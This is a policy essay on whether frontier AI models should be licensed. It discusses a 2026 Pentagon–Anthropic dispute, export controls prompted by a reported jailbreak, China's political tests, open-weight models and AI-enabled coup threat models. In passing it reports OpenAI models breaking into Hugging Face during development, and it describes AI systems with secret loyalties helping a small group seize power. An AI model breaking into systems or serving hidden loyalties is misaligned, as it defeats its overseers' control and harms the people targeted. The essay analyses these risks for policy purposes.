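- In a 2006 survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, 18% of nearly 1,000 FDA scientists said someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to change or leave out information or conclusions. Most of the scientists who received the survey did not reply, and those with complaints may have been more likely to.

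Open interference in decisions about particular drugs therefore seems to have been rare, at least until recently, but quieter pressure may be fairly common. The FDA's record could also make AI licensing look safer than it would be. Presidents have no interest in most drugs, whereas an AI regulator would review a small number of famous products from companies that argue with politicians in public.

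### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government had no AI licence to withhold in 2026, but it used other powers against developers. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the first dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It said Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

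Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions on how the military could use it. If it did not, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and banned any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

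The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as evidence of risk. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

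Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, writing that they appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation", as Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The company showed that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

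The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and in that case the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. They held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

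The two statutes differ in whose actions they cover, which matters for anyone drafting a licensing law. The statute Lin applied covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. The one before the D.C. Circuit covers sabotage or other manipulation by "any person", which can more easily include an American company that is open about its restrictions. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

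On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It said in its petition that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to rehear the case.

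The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer and was free to choose another supplier. It also had a serious argument that it could not depend on software whose maker might object to a mission. But the ban on contractors went far beyond choosing a supplier, and Trump and Hegseth's posts gave Lin good reason to see it as punishment. Officials with the same motives could have done more damage under a licensing law, because a company without a licence could not sell its model to anyone, while Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public throughout the dispute.

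### The export controls and the delay of GPT-5.6

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not readily separate foreign nationals from other users, so it shut off both models for everyone.

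The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said the order cited national security authorities and concerned reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, says that Amazon reportedly told the administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and that the White House worried about China getting the model.

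That is a plausible safety reason, given how good Mythos is at finding software flaws. But Anthropic said government officials had helped test the models and assured the company that they were safe. Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the case against the models then rested on verbal evidence, with no report from expert evaluators. The government lifted the controls after weeks of private talks. Fable was back by 17 July, with tighter safeguards that sent more requests to weaker models.

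The evidence that the export controls were further punishment is much weaker than in the Pentagon case, where officials said publicly that they were angry with Anthropic. The government had been discussing joint work on Mythos with the company since April, and the new safeguards suggest that the jailbreak was at least part of the reason for the controls. But without seeing the order or the evidence behind it, outsiders can't tell whether the government would have treated a company on better terms with the White House more leniently.

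OpenAI may have received a similar phone call. Londoño writes that it delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that summer to comply with a reported request from the White House. He complains that nobody knows what made either company's models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. The voluntary review under Order 14409 was not due to be ready until the start of August, so the request may have been an improvised version of that review. If so, a company with no public quarrel with the administration also had to wait, which is some evidence that the administration did not plan to single out Anthropic.

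Officials could use even the voluntary review as leverage over developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the review's criteria are classified, so developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them. Officials could also favour companies when they help choose the "trusted partners", because those partners could fix their software or build new products before their competitors saw the model.

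### China's political test for chatbots

China already requires a form of permission before companies offer generative AI to the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules exempt systems that companies use internally or offer only abroad.

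The same rules say AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. A technical standard from February 2024 turns this into a test. The developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a separate bank of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions, including some on China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics.

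These criteria are far more precise than anything the White House has published, and many companies satisfy them. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. But officials keep some discretion. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with questions about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and that the process could take months.

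China's system is a warning that legislators might write political criteria into a licence, in addition to the risk that officials might abuse one. Making such criteria clear doesn't prevent political control. Even an American licence limited to catastrophic risks would therefore need to bar regulators from considering a model's opinions. Broader categories such as "misinformation" or "bias" would be much easier to misuse, whichever party held power.

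### Does the First Amendment forbid a licence?

American courts would probably strike down a licence that resembled China's. A rule that requires official permission to speak or publish is a "prior restraint", which the Supreme Court treats as the most suspect kind of limit on speech. Out of Control argues that requiring drug-style approval for tools that generate speech sounds like an unconstitutional prior restraint.

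The leading case on licensing systems is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so and the state convicted him, although it agreed that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that a censorship system needs certain safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the film is unprotected by the First Amendment.
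- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court rules can only preserve the status quo.
- The court must decide promptly.

Drug approval instead makes the company prove its case and wait for a decision, so if *Freedman* applied to AI models, Congress could not simply copy the FDA's process. The blocking power that senators were discussing in September 2026 might survive a court challenge more easily if the government had to act quickly and defend its decision before a judge.

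*Freedman* may well not apply. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech, or whose speech they would be. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as speech. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that permit systems that are not based on the content of speech do not need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, though their standards must be clear enough for a court to apply. Testing whether an AI agent can break into a computer network looks more like inspecting a machine than censoring a film.

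Publishing a model's weights is a harder case. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the source code of encryption software was speech, and that the government's export licensing scheme for it was a prior restraint without adequate safeguards. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the ruling never became a precedent. A developer of open-weight models could still make the same argument. The government would reply that weights, unlike source code, are billions of numbers that no programmer can read, and that people download them to run the model.

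### Could the regulator be independent?

One traditional way to protect a regulator from political pressure is to make it an independent commission, whose members the president can remove only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court largely ruled out that option on 29 June 2026, when it held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect them from such dismissal.

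The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power includes making binding rules for private companies, deciding cases against them and suing them in federal court. A commission that licensed AI models would almost certainly exercise that power. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would not share.

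*Slaughter* leaves an AI regulator no worse off than the FDA, whose commissioner the president can already dismiss. For protection from political pressure, the FDA has relied on career scientists, outside advisers, courts that can examine the record, and a strong custom of leaving decisions about particular drugs to the scientists. The Plan B case shows that these defences can fail for years. The Court also left open whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency head, so even career reviewers might become less secure in their jobs.

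Congress can still control how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. If an AI commission had five members, at most three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes for any decision, those three members could not approve or reject a model without a vote from outside their party.

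The president could respond by dismissing both of those members. The remaining three could not make any decisions, so no new model could go on sale if the law required drug-style approval, while developers could release whatever they liked if the law only gave the commission a power to block. A president who wanted either result could get it by firing two people, unless the law let a court or another agency act in the commission's place.

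### Is informal control worse?

Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval but argues that the White House's approach may be even worse. A statute creating an approval system would specify what officials could do, require them to publish their reasons, and let companies appeal. In 2026 the government could instead use whatever legal tool was available, and companies could not have expected it to use export controls. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and puts officials under proper oversight.

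The comparison is fair only if the new law has these protections and officials obey it. The statute that Lin applied required Hegseth to consult his officials, explain his decision in writing and find that no milder measure would do. The government conceded procedural errors, and the record did not show what milder measures it had considered. The safeguards gave Lin grounds to overturn the designation, though they had not prevented it.

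| Government action in 2026 | Safeguard that would have helped | Why it might not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic | Court review, which did block it | The judge needed 27 days, and some contractors may already have backed away |
| Supply-chain designation | Notice and a chance to reply before the decision | One of the two statutes lets officials delay notice when national security is urgent |
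| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Published criteria, written evidence and a quick hearing | A real jailbreak could justify an emergency suspension |
| Delay of GPT-5.6 | A deadline for review and a public record of official requests | OpenAI could still choose to wait |

A fair hearing might have made the most difference to the supply-chain designation. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and a hearing would have let the company explain, before the decision, why this was technically impossible. That would have helped if the Pentagon had made an honest mistake, but Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic. In that case, better information would not have changed the decision, and only a court could have protected the company.

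Export controls would appeal to an official who wants to avoid scrutiny, because the 2018 law behind them exempts most decisions from the usual public notice requirements and from ordinary judicial review. Companies can still bring constitutional claims. A licensing law would not remove this power, or the Pentagon's power over its suppliers, unless Congress said so. Without such a provision, a president who could not get the regulator to withdraw a licence could still ask the Commerce Department to ban foreign users. Congress could make the licensing law the only way to stop an American release on safety grounds, but it would probably be reluctant to limit national security powers that the government also uses against China.

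The regulator would need some power to act in an emergency, and drug law provides a useful model. If a drug poses an "imminent hazard" to public health, the health secretary can suspend its approval at once, but must make the decision personally, promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. A secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. A similar rule would have let the government stop access to Mythos 5 on the day it learned of a serious jailbreak. The government would then have had to show its evidence within days, with classified parts going to a judge in private.

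Informal requests are harder to control, and a licence could increase the pressure to comply with them. OpenAI had no legal duty to delay GPT-5.6. It would have even more reason to agree to such a request if the same officials also decided on its next five models. A right of appeal is of little use to a company that has not received a formal decision. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that regulators may not use threats against companies to suppress speech, but a developer would have to sue the agency that approves its products to rely on that ruling.

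Congress could require the regulator to publish every contact with the White House about a particular model, along with any request to delay a release. It could also let people other than developers sue. The plaintiffs in the *Tummino* cases were women and health groups who wanted easier access to Plan B, not the company that made it. Under an AI law, businesses that lost access to Fable in June 2026 could similarly sue, since they would not depend on the regulator for future approvals.

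## Would licensing concentrate advanced AI in a few hands?

The customers who lost Fable and Mythos in June 2026 had no copies of the models to fall back on, because Anthropic does not publish the weights. Critics of licensing expect it to leave many more people dependent on a few companies in this way. Their concentration objection combines three claims:

- Fewer companies would compete, because small developers could not afford approval.
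- The public would lose access to capable models, especially open-weight ones.
- Licensed companies and the state would together hold capabilities that nobody else has.

Any of these could be true without the others. Twenty developers might compete to sell access to models that nobody is allowed to download. A country with many open-weight models might also have a much stronger model that only its developer and an intelligence agency can use.

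### What approval would cost a small developer

Some approval costs are about the same for every company. A developer with 50 employees needs a secure test environment, a red team, studies with volunteers and a written application, just like a developer with 5,000. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulated companies often have a whole department to deal with their regulator, and that smaller AI developers would be less able to meet demanding reporting rules.

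Suppose approval costs $50 million per model, and one developer has a training budget of $1 billion while another has $20 million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what approval of a frontier model would cost.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Training plus approval | $1.05 billion | $70 million |
| Increase in cost | 5% | 250% |
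| Increase if developers with budgets under $100 million are exempt | 5% | None |

The regulator might also refuse the model after the developer has spent the money. If training costs T, approval costs C and the chance of approval is q, a developer breaks even on average only if an approved model would earn at least (T + C)/q. With an 80% chance of approval, the large developer's model would have to earn about $1.31 billion, compared with $1 billion without licensing. The small developer's would have to earn $87.5 million, compared with $20 million, and few investors would back a company that had to earn more than four times as much because of licensing.

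The exemption solves this problem for the developer with $20 million but not for one with $200 million, whose costs would rise by 25% and which is much more likely to become a serious competitor to Anthropic or OpenAI. The exemption also creates a sharp jump in costs at the threshold. A developer that raised its training budget from $99 million to $101 million would owe another $50 million for approval.

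French companies face a similar threshold, because many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below that size, presumably because a successful new product would push them over the threshold. They estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by more than 5%. An AI developer would find it harder to stay small, because its models would soon fall behind, but it might still put off a larger training run or divide its spending between two companies.

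Congress could avoid an abrupt jump in licensing costs by charging every developer a share of its training budget. At 5%, a developer with a $1 billion budget would pay $50 million, and one with a $20 million budget would pay $1 million. If the small developer's tests cost $50 million, taxpayers or large developers would have to cover the other $49 million. The FDA does something similar on a smaller scale when it waives the application fee for a small company's first drug, but the company still pays for its trials.

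### What happened to small drug companies

The history of drug regulation suggests that licensing can severely harm small companies. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, studied how the FDA's stricter rules after 1962 affected companies with different research budgets, using British trends to account for other causes of the industry's slowdown. The smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest had only a moderate decline and apparently gained overall, because they sold more with fewer competitors. Drug innovation also became more concentrated in large multinational companies, which could afford the higher costs and move some of their research abroad.

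This evidence applies best to an AI law that covers small developers. Clinical trials can cost far more than finding a promising molecule, so a small drug company may make a discovery and still be unable to bring it to market. In frontier AI, training itself is so expensive that a company without a great deal of money never reaches the point of applying for approval. The extra cost of a licence would matter most to companies that can afford to train a good model but have little money left over.

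Thomas's finding that the largest companies gained is also a reason to look closely at what they ask for, although gaining from a rule does not prove regulatory capture. If OpenAI's costs rose by 5% but a dozen smaller competitors stopped competing, OpenAI could benefit overall.

### Could approval help new companies?

An approval system could also make it easier for new companies to find customers. The argument comes from a mathematical model in Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, which works in four steps:

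1. Neither the company nor the regulator knows exactly how good a new product is. What they know is equivalent to θ successes in n trials, which gives an estimated quality of θ/n.
2. The company can run more tests at its own expense, and the regulator sees the results.
3. The regulator sets a higher standard than the company would choose, so the company runs more tests than it otherwise would.
4. Customers learn the results. Each uses one product at a time, and abandoning a product is costly. Because customers are less uncertain about the alternatives, they leave an inferior product sooner.

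The tests help even when they do not change the estimate. In the model, the variance of the estimate is θ(n − θ)/[n²(n + 1)]. If a start-up's software succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, the estimate is 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If it succeeded in 60 of 100, the estimate is still 60%, but the standard deviation is only about 5 points, so a hospital would know much better what it was buying.

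Carpenter and colleagues show that customers in the model also switch faster to a cheaper product of the same quality. This would help a newcomer, which often has to offer a better or cheaper product to win customers from a familiar name. As some evidence of the effect, they cite a 2009 study of professional licensing by Marc Law and Mindy Marks, which argued that licences reduced discrimination against minority workers in occupations where customers struggled to judge quality. An unknown AI company has a similar problem, because a hospital may choose Anthropic or OpenAI simply because it has heard of them.

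The model includes only one company at the approval stage, so the benefit to newcomers is an inference rather than one of its results. It also leaves out some costs of regulation and assumes that customers learn the test results, though Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that even doctors often don't hear about the results of drug trials. Much of the benefit disappears if customers think the company has fooled the regulator or is colluding with it.

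A certificate is also more useful when a product is hard to abandon. It adds little for a programmer who can try a new model for an afternoon and go back to the old one. A bank that has rebuilt its systems around a model cannot go back so easily, so it would value reliable test results much more.

How much approval helped would also depend on what the regulator tested. A hospital would learn something useful from an approval that covered the accuracy of medical advice, but very little from a narrow licence, which might show only that a start-up's model was unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. The broad licence that would do most to build trust in newcomers would therefore also be the hardest for them to afford.

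### Howard's case for open models

Some critics care less about the number of companies than about whether anyone else can have the weights. The best-known argument of this kind is *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems, was responding to the proposals in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The argument runs as follows:

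1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm. The same is true of a general-purpose model.
2. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore have to keep people from using the model directly. The public will get a restricted service such as ChatGPT.
3. People with the full model will have large advantages over everyone else. They can study and alter the weights, remove restrictions, and use the model to build its successor.
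4. Anyone who wants power will try to join them, by paying for a training run, stealing the weights, or getting a job at a licensed company or the agency that oversees it.
5. A small group could end up more powerful than any state, and history suggests that such inequalities lead to violence or subservience.

Howard adds that a licensing board with the final say over who may build the technology might itself become the most powerful group in the world.

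The essay argues that if AI stops improving before it becomes very dangerous, licensing will be unnecessary and may protect a few companies, but "we can live with it". If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the essay argues, unequal access will be a disaster. So a reader who expects AI to be extremely powerful has more reason to take the argument seriously.

Howard would regulate the use of AI in risky settings such as medicine and require companies to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. Governments would protect likely targets, for instance by securing machines that print DNA. Everyone would have access to the best models, and the many people who wanted to prevent harm would use them to stop the few who wanted to cause it.

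One serious weakness of the argument is its assumption that many defenders will usually beat a few attackers. That is reasonable for spam but much less so for an engineered epidemic, which one group might start before millions of well-meaning people with the same model could make enough vaccine.

Howard also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do no harm until somebody uses them. But the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened during development. The essay's claim that "we have time" also looks weaker now, because it relied partly on a forecast that gave transformative AI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043, and models have since improved very quickly.

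### Open-weight models in late 2026

Since Howard wrote, open-weight models have become much more capable, and Chinese companies have taken the lead in making them. Discussion used to center on Meta's Llama models, but *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) observed in February that all the prominent releases of the previous year had come from China.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The same week, the American start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model for customers who want to adapt it extensively to their own needs.

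How far open models are behind depends on what researchers measure:

- On a general index of capability, the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, Epoch AI, a research group, reported in May.
- In cyber capabilities the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.
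- A comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth.

Most people who use open models don't need the best model available. A business can run an open model on its own computers, keep its data private and adapt the model without asking anyone. Such a business would have kept its model in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost theirs. Open models are also often cheaper. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated in July that the median leading open model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less.

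Supporters of open models fear losing access to them. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries writes that opponents want to leave people with models "trapped behind a steel cage of corporate firewalls" that repeat only official opinions. Licensing with a high threshold need not go that far, because most open models would be too weak to need approval. But it would treat open and closed models very differently near the frontier. Anthropic could win approval for Fable because of the model's safeguards, while the developer of an equally capable open-weight model could not rely on safeguards, because any user can remove them.

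Even a narrow licence could restrict a growing number of open models as they improve. If open models are as far behind in biology as they are in hacking, they could match Mythos 5.1's ability to help with known weapons around the spring of 2027. A regulator that took the risk seriously would then have to refuse permission to publish the weights of the best new American models.

### What would a refusal achieve?

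Refusing a license would do considerable harm and, as long as foreign developers kept publishing, have limited benefit. Castro warns that American companies would have to comply with a pre-approval law while foreign open-weight models remained available online. If Congress let Americans keep using those models, the law would mainly handicap developers such as Thinking Machines. If Congress banned them, law-abiding businesses would lose access, but criminals could still download copies.

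A six-month lead would still have some benefit, because it would give software companies time to fix flaws. In October, Epoch AI showed how AI can help attackers when defenders are slower. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before most users receive them, and an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The same model could also help defenders look for flaws, but users still waiting for the update would remain exposed.

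A regulator could delay an open release instead of forbidding it. It might let a developer sell access through its own service immediately but publish the weights six months later, after hospitals and power companies had patched their systems. A delay would work better against hacking than against biological threats, because software companies can distribute a fix overnight, while a country might need years to prepare for a new kind of epidemic.

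### Exclusive access and AI-enabled coups

Even if the public had good models, a few people might have much better ones. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines the most extreme danger, which is that a small group could use AI to seize a country. Anyone who tries this today needs help from many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do those people's work, a small group might no longer need their consent.

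Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could concentrate power in a few hands. AI systems might be loyal to whoever runs the government or company that uses them. An insider might build secret loyalties into them. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, designing weapons or persuading the public. Because AI can also speed up AI research, a group that started a few months ahead might increase its lead.

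Licensing most directly affects exclusive access, since it creates a period when only the developer and the government have a model. METR's time horizons give a rough idea of the advantage this provides. If they double every 3.6 months, a group that is d months ahead can give its models software tasks 2^(d/3.6) times as long. With a one-month lead, the tasks can be about 20% longer, and with a six-month lead, more than 200% longer. Being able to complete longer software tasks is not the same as being able to overthrow a government, but the calculation suggests that a 30-day review is much less worrying than a refusal that lets officials and the developer keep using the model for another year.

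Some companies in the United States already had privileged access to advanced AI in 2026, without a licensing system. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, to help them strengthen their defences. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Mythos lets a smaller and less expert group disrupt important computer systems, which might help coup plotters at a critical moment.

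The example supports only part of the argument. Giving several rival companies access is less exclusive than limiting it to Anthropic, and it would be hard to get Apple, Google and a bank to join the same conspiracy. But each partner is another place where someone could steal or misuse the model, and companies outside the project had to wait for access.

Order 14409 gave the government a say in choosing partners, so the administration would in effect help decide which companies could join programmes like Glasswing, as The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* pointed out.

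### Oversight of the people with access

Davidson and colleagues recommend several forms of oversight for advanced AI:

- Developers should share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has them to itself.
- Developers and governments should set rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, including in government contracts, and independent teams should test whether the systems obey.
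- Developers should look for secret loyalties in their models, publish the results, and protect versions without safeguards from unauthorised use.
- Governments should require these measures and build up technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.
- Armed forces should buy AI systems from more than one supplier, and no one person should control enough of them to stage a coup.
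- Governments should avoid putting all advanced development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

Licensing is usually meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who might misuse them, which conflicts with sharing those capabilities more widely. But a developer could share a model without publishing it, for example by giving congressional investigators supervised access to the model the executive branch uses, or by letting several competing security companies test it.

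The 2026 arrangements did not go nearly this far. Order 14409 provided for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use when developers gave officials early access to their models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Such rules could keep officials from leaking a model or using it for unrelated work, but they would not let Congress or a court check what officials did with it.

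Licensing could also give power to the agency that tests the models. Warner's July bill would give the weights of frontier models to the NSA, which spies on foreign computer networks as well as helping to defend American ones. An NSA analyst with the weights of a model like Mythos would have a working tool for breaking into computers, whereas an FDA reviewer gains no power from having a sample of Ozempic. Congress could instead give the testing to a civilian agency, forbid it to keep the weights afterwards, and require a separate legal process before an intelligence agency could use the model for its own operations.

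### Would power be less concentrated without a licence?

Supporters of licensing can answer that AI is already concentrated. Only a handful of American companies are at the frontier, even though none of them has ever needed a licence. Carpenter and Ezell see reasons to expect rising training costs to keep favouring a few dominant developers. An extra $50 million for approval is unlikely to keep out a company that can raise the $1 billion needed to train a model.

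Howard also describes several causes of concentration that would remain without licensing. Google has vast amounts of data, designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and uses AI to improve its technology. Better products then attract more users, who give it more data.

Developers also have stronger models than the ones they sell, such as the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. They already have exclusive access to these models and can decide how long that lasts. If a company's leaders wanted to use such a model to gain political power, competitors and customers might not find out in time, because they may not know the model exists.

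A licensing agency could demand a list of a developer's unreleased models, check who has access to versions without safeguards, and make the developer's permission to operate depend on proper controls. It could be the only outsider able to discover what these models are and who can use them. Independent evaluators such as METR get access only with the developer's permission, and competing developers limit one another's power in the market but cannot inspect one another's computers.

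This reply is persuasive about inspection but less so about approval before release. A veto over sales alone would not apply to a secret model that the company never planned to sell. It might even increase the company's advantage by keeping a competitor's equally powerful model off the market.

The regulator could also stop being an independent check. If officials depended on a developer's models for intelligence or political work, they would have a reason to protect the developer from competitors, and the developer would have a reason to give them what they wanted. Such an alliance would be harder to maintain if there were several suppliers. One company's refusal, like Anthropic's in its dispute with the Pentagon, is only partial protection, since officials can look for a more willing supplier. If officials needed several developers to agree, any one of them could refuse.

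### Which claims hold under which licence?

A broad licence would require approval for general-purpose models of many sizes and cover harms from bad medical advice to biological weapons. A narrow licence would apply only to frontier models and require tests only for catastrophic risks.

| Claim | Broad licence | Narrow licence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer companies would compete | Probably, especially among small developers | Mostly false at the frontier, but it could hold back companies trying to catch up |
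| The public would lose access to capable models | Yes, for many American open-weight models | At first only for the most capable open-weight models, but probably for more of them later |
| Licensed companies and the state would hold exclusive capabilities | Possible | At least as likely, unless the law also controls internal and official use |

The argument that licensing harms competition is strongest against a broad licence. The small drug companies in Thomas's study had to meet much the same requirements as the largest ones, and a broad AI law would put small developers in the same position. Greater trust in approved products might make up for some of the damage, but only for companies that could pay for the tests. Under a narrow licence, public money for testing and fees that rise gradually would help developers with budgets of a few hundred million dollars, who would be too large for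 an exemption limited to the smallest developers.

Losing open-weight models would be a real drawback of either licence. The loss would be easier to justify for a model that could help start an epidemic than for one that might give poor legal advice, so the case for a narrow licence is stronger. That case would be much weaker if a foreign developer had already published an equally dangerous model.

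Narrowing the licence does not help with exclusive access. A narrow licence would keep the models most useful for hacking or making weapons from the public, but the developer and the government would still have them. Congress would therefore have to decide, for every model that officials refused to release, who could keep using it and who would oversee those users.

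## Do other forms of regulation avoid these objections?

Neither the United States nor the EU requires developers to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model. American states require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU can order changes to models already on sale, and members of Congress have proposed private auditors and emergency shutdown powers. But companies could also capture an auditor, politicians could misuse a shutdown order, and any rule with a fixed cost burdens small developers most. The alternatives also differ in which harms they cover and whether they act before or after harm occurs.

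### Publishing plans and reporting incidents

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and respond to catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to state officials. Illinois enacted a similar law in 2026, the only one of the three to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

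State legislators turned to disclosure partly because of the fight over California's vetoed bill, SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

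Disclosure largely avoids the political pressure objection, because no official can block a product. A hostile state government could demand more information or sue over a late report, but the developer could keep selling its model. Small developers also avoid most of the cost, since the main duties under California's law apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The laws cover few of the harms that chatbots do to one person at a time. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of $1 billion, as The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* explains. Even within that category, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company may not have had to report the break-in to California.

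Companies have little reason to capture an official who decides so little, but they can weaken a disclosure law through what they disclose. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework and chooses its own risk thresholds. Because it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its promises, it has a reason to promise little.

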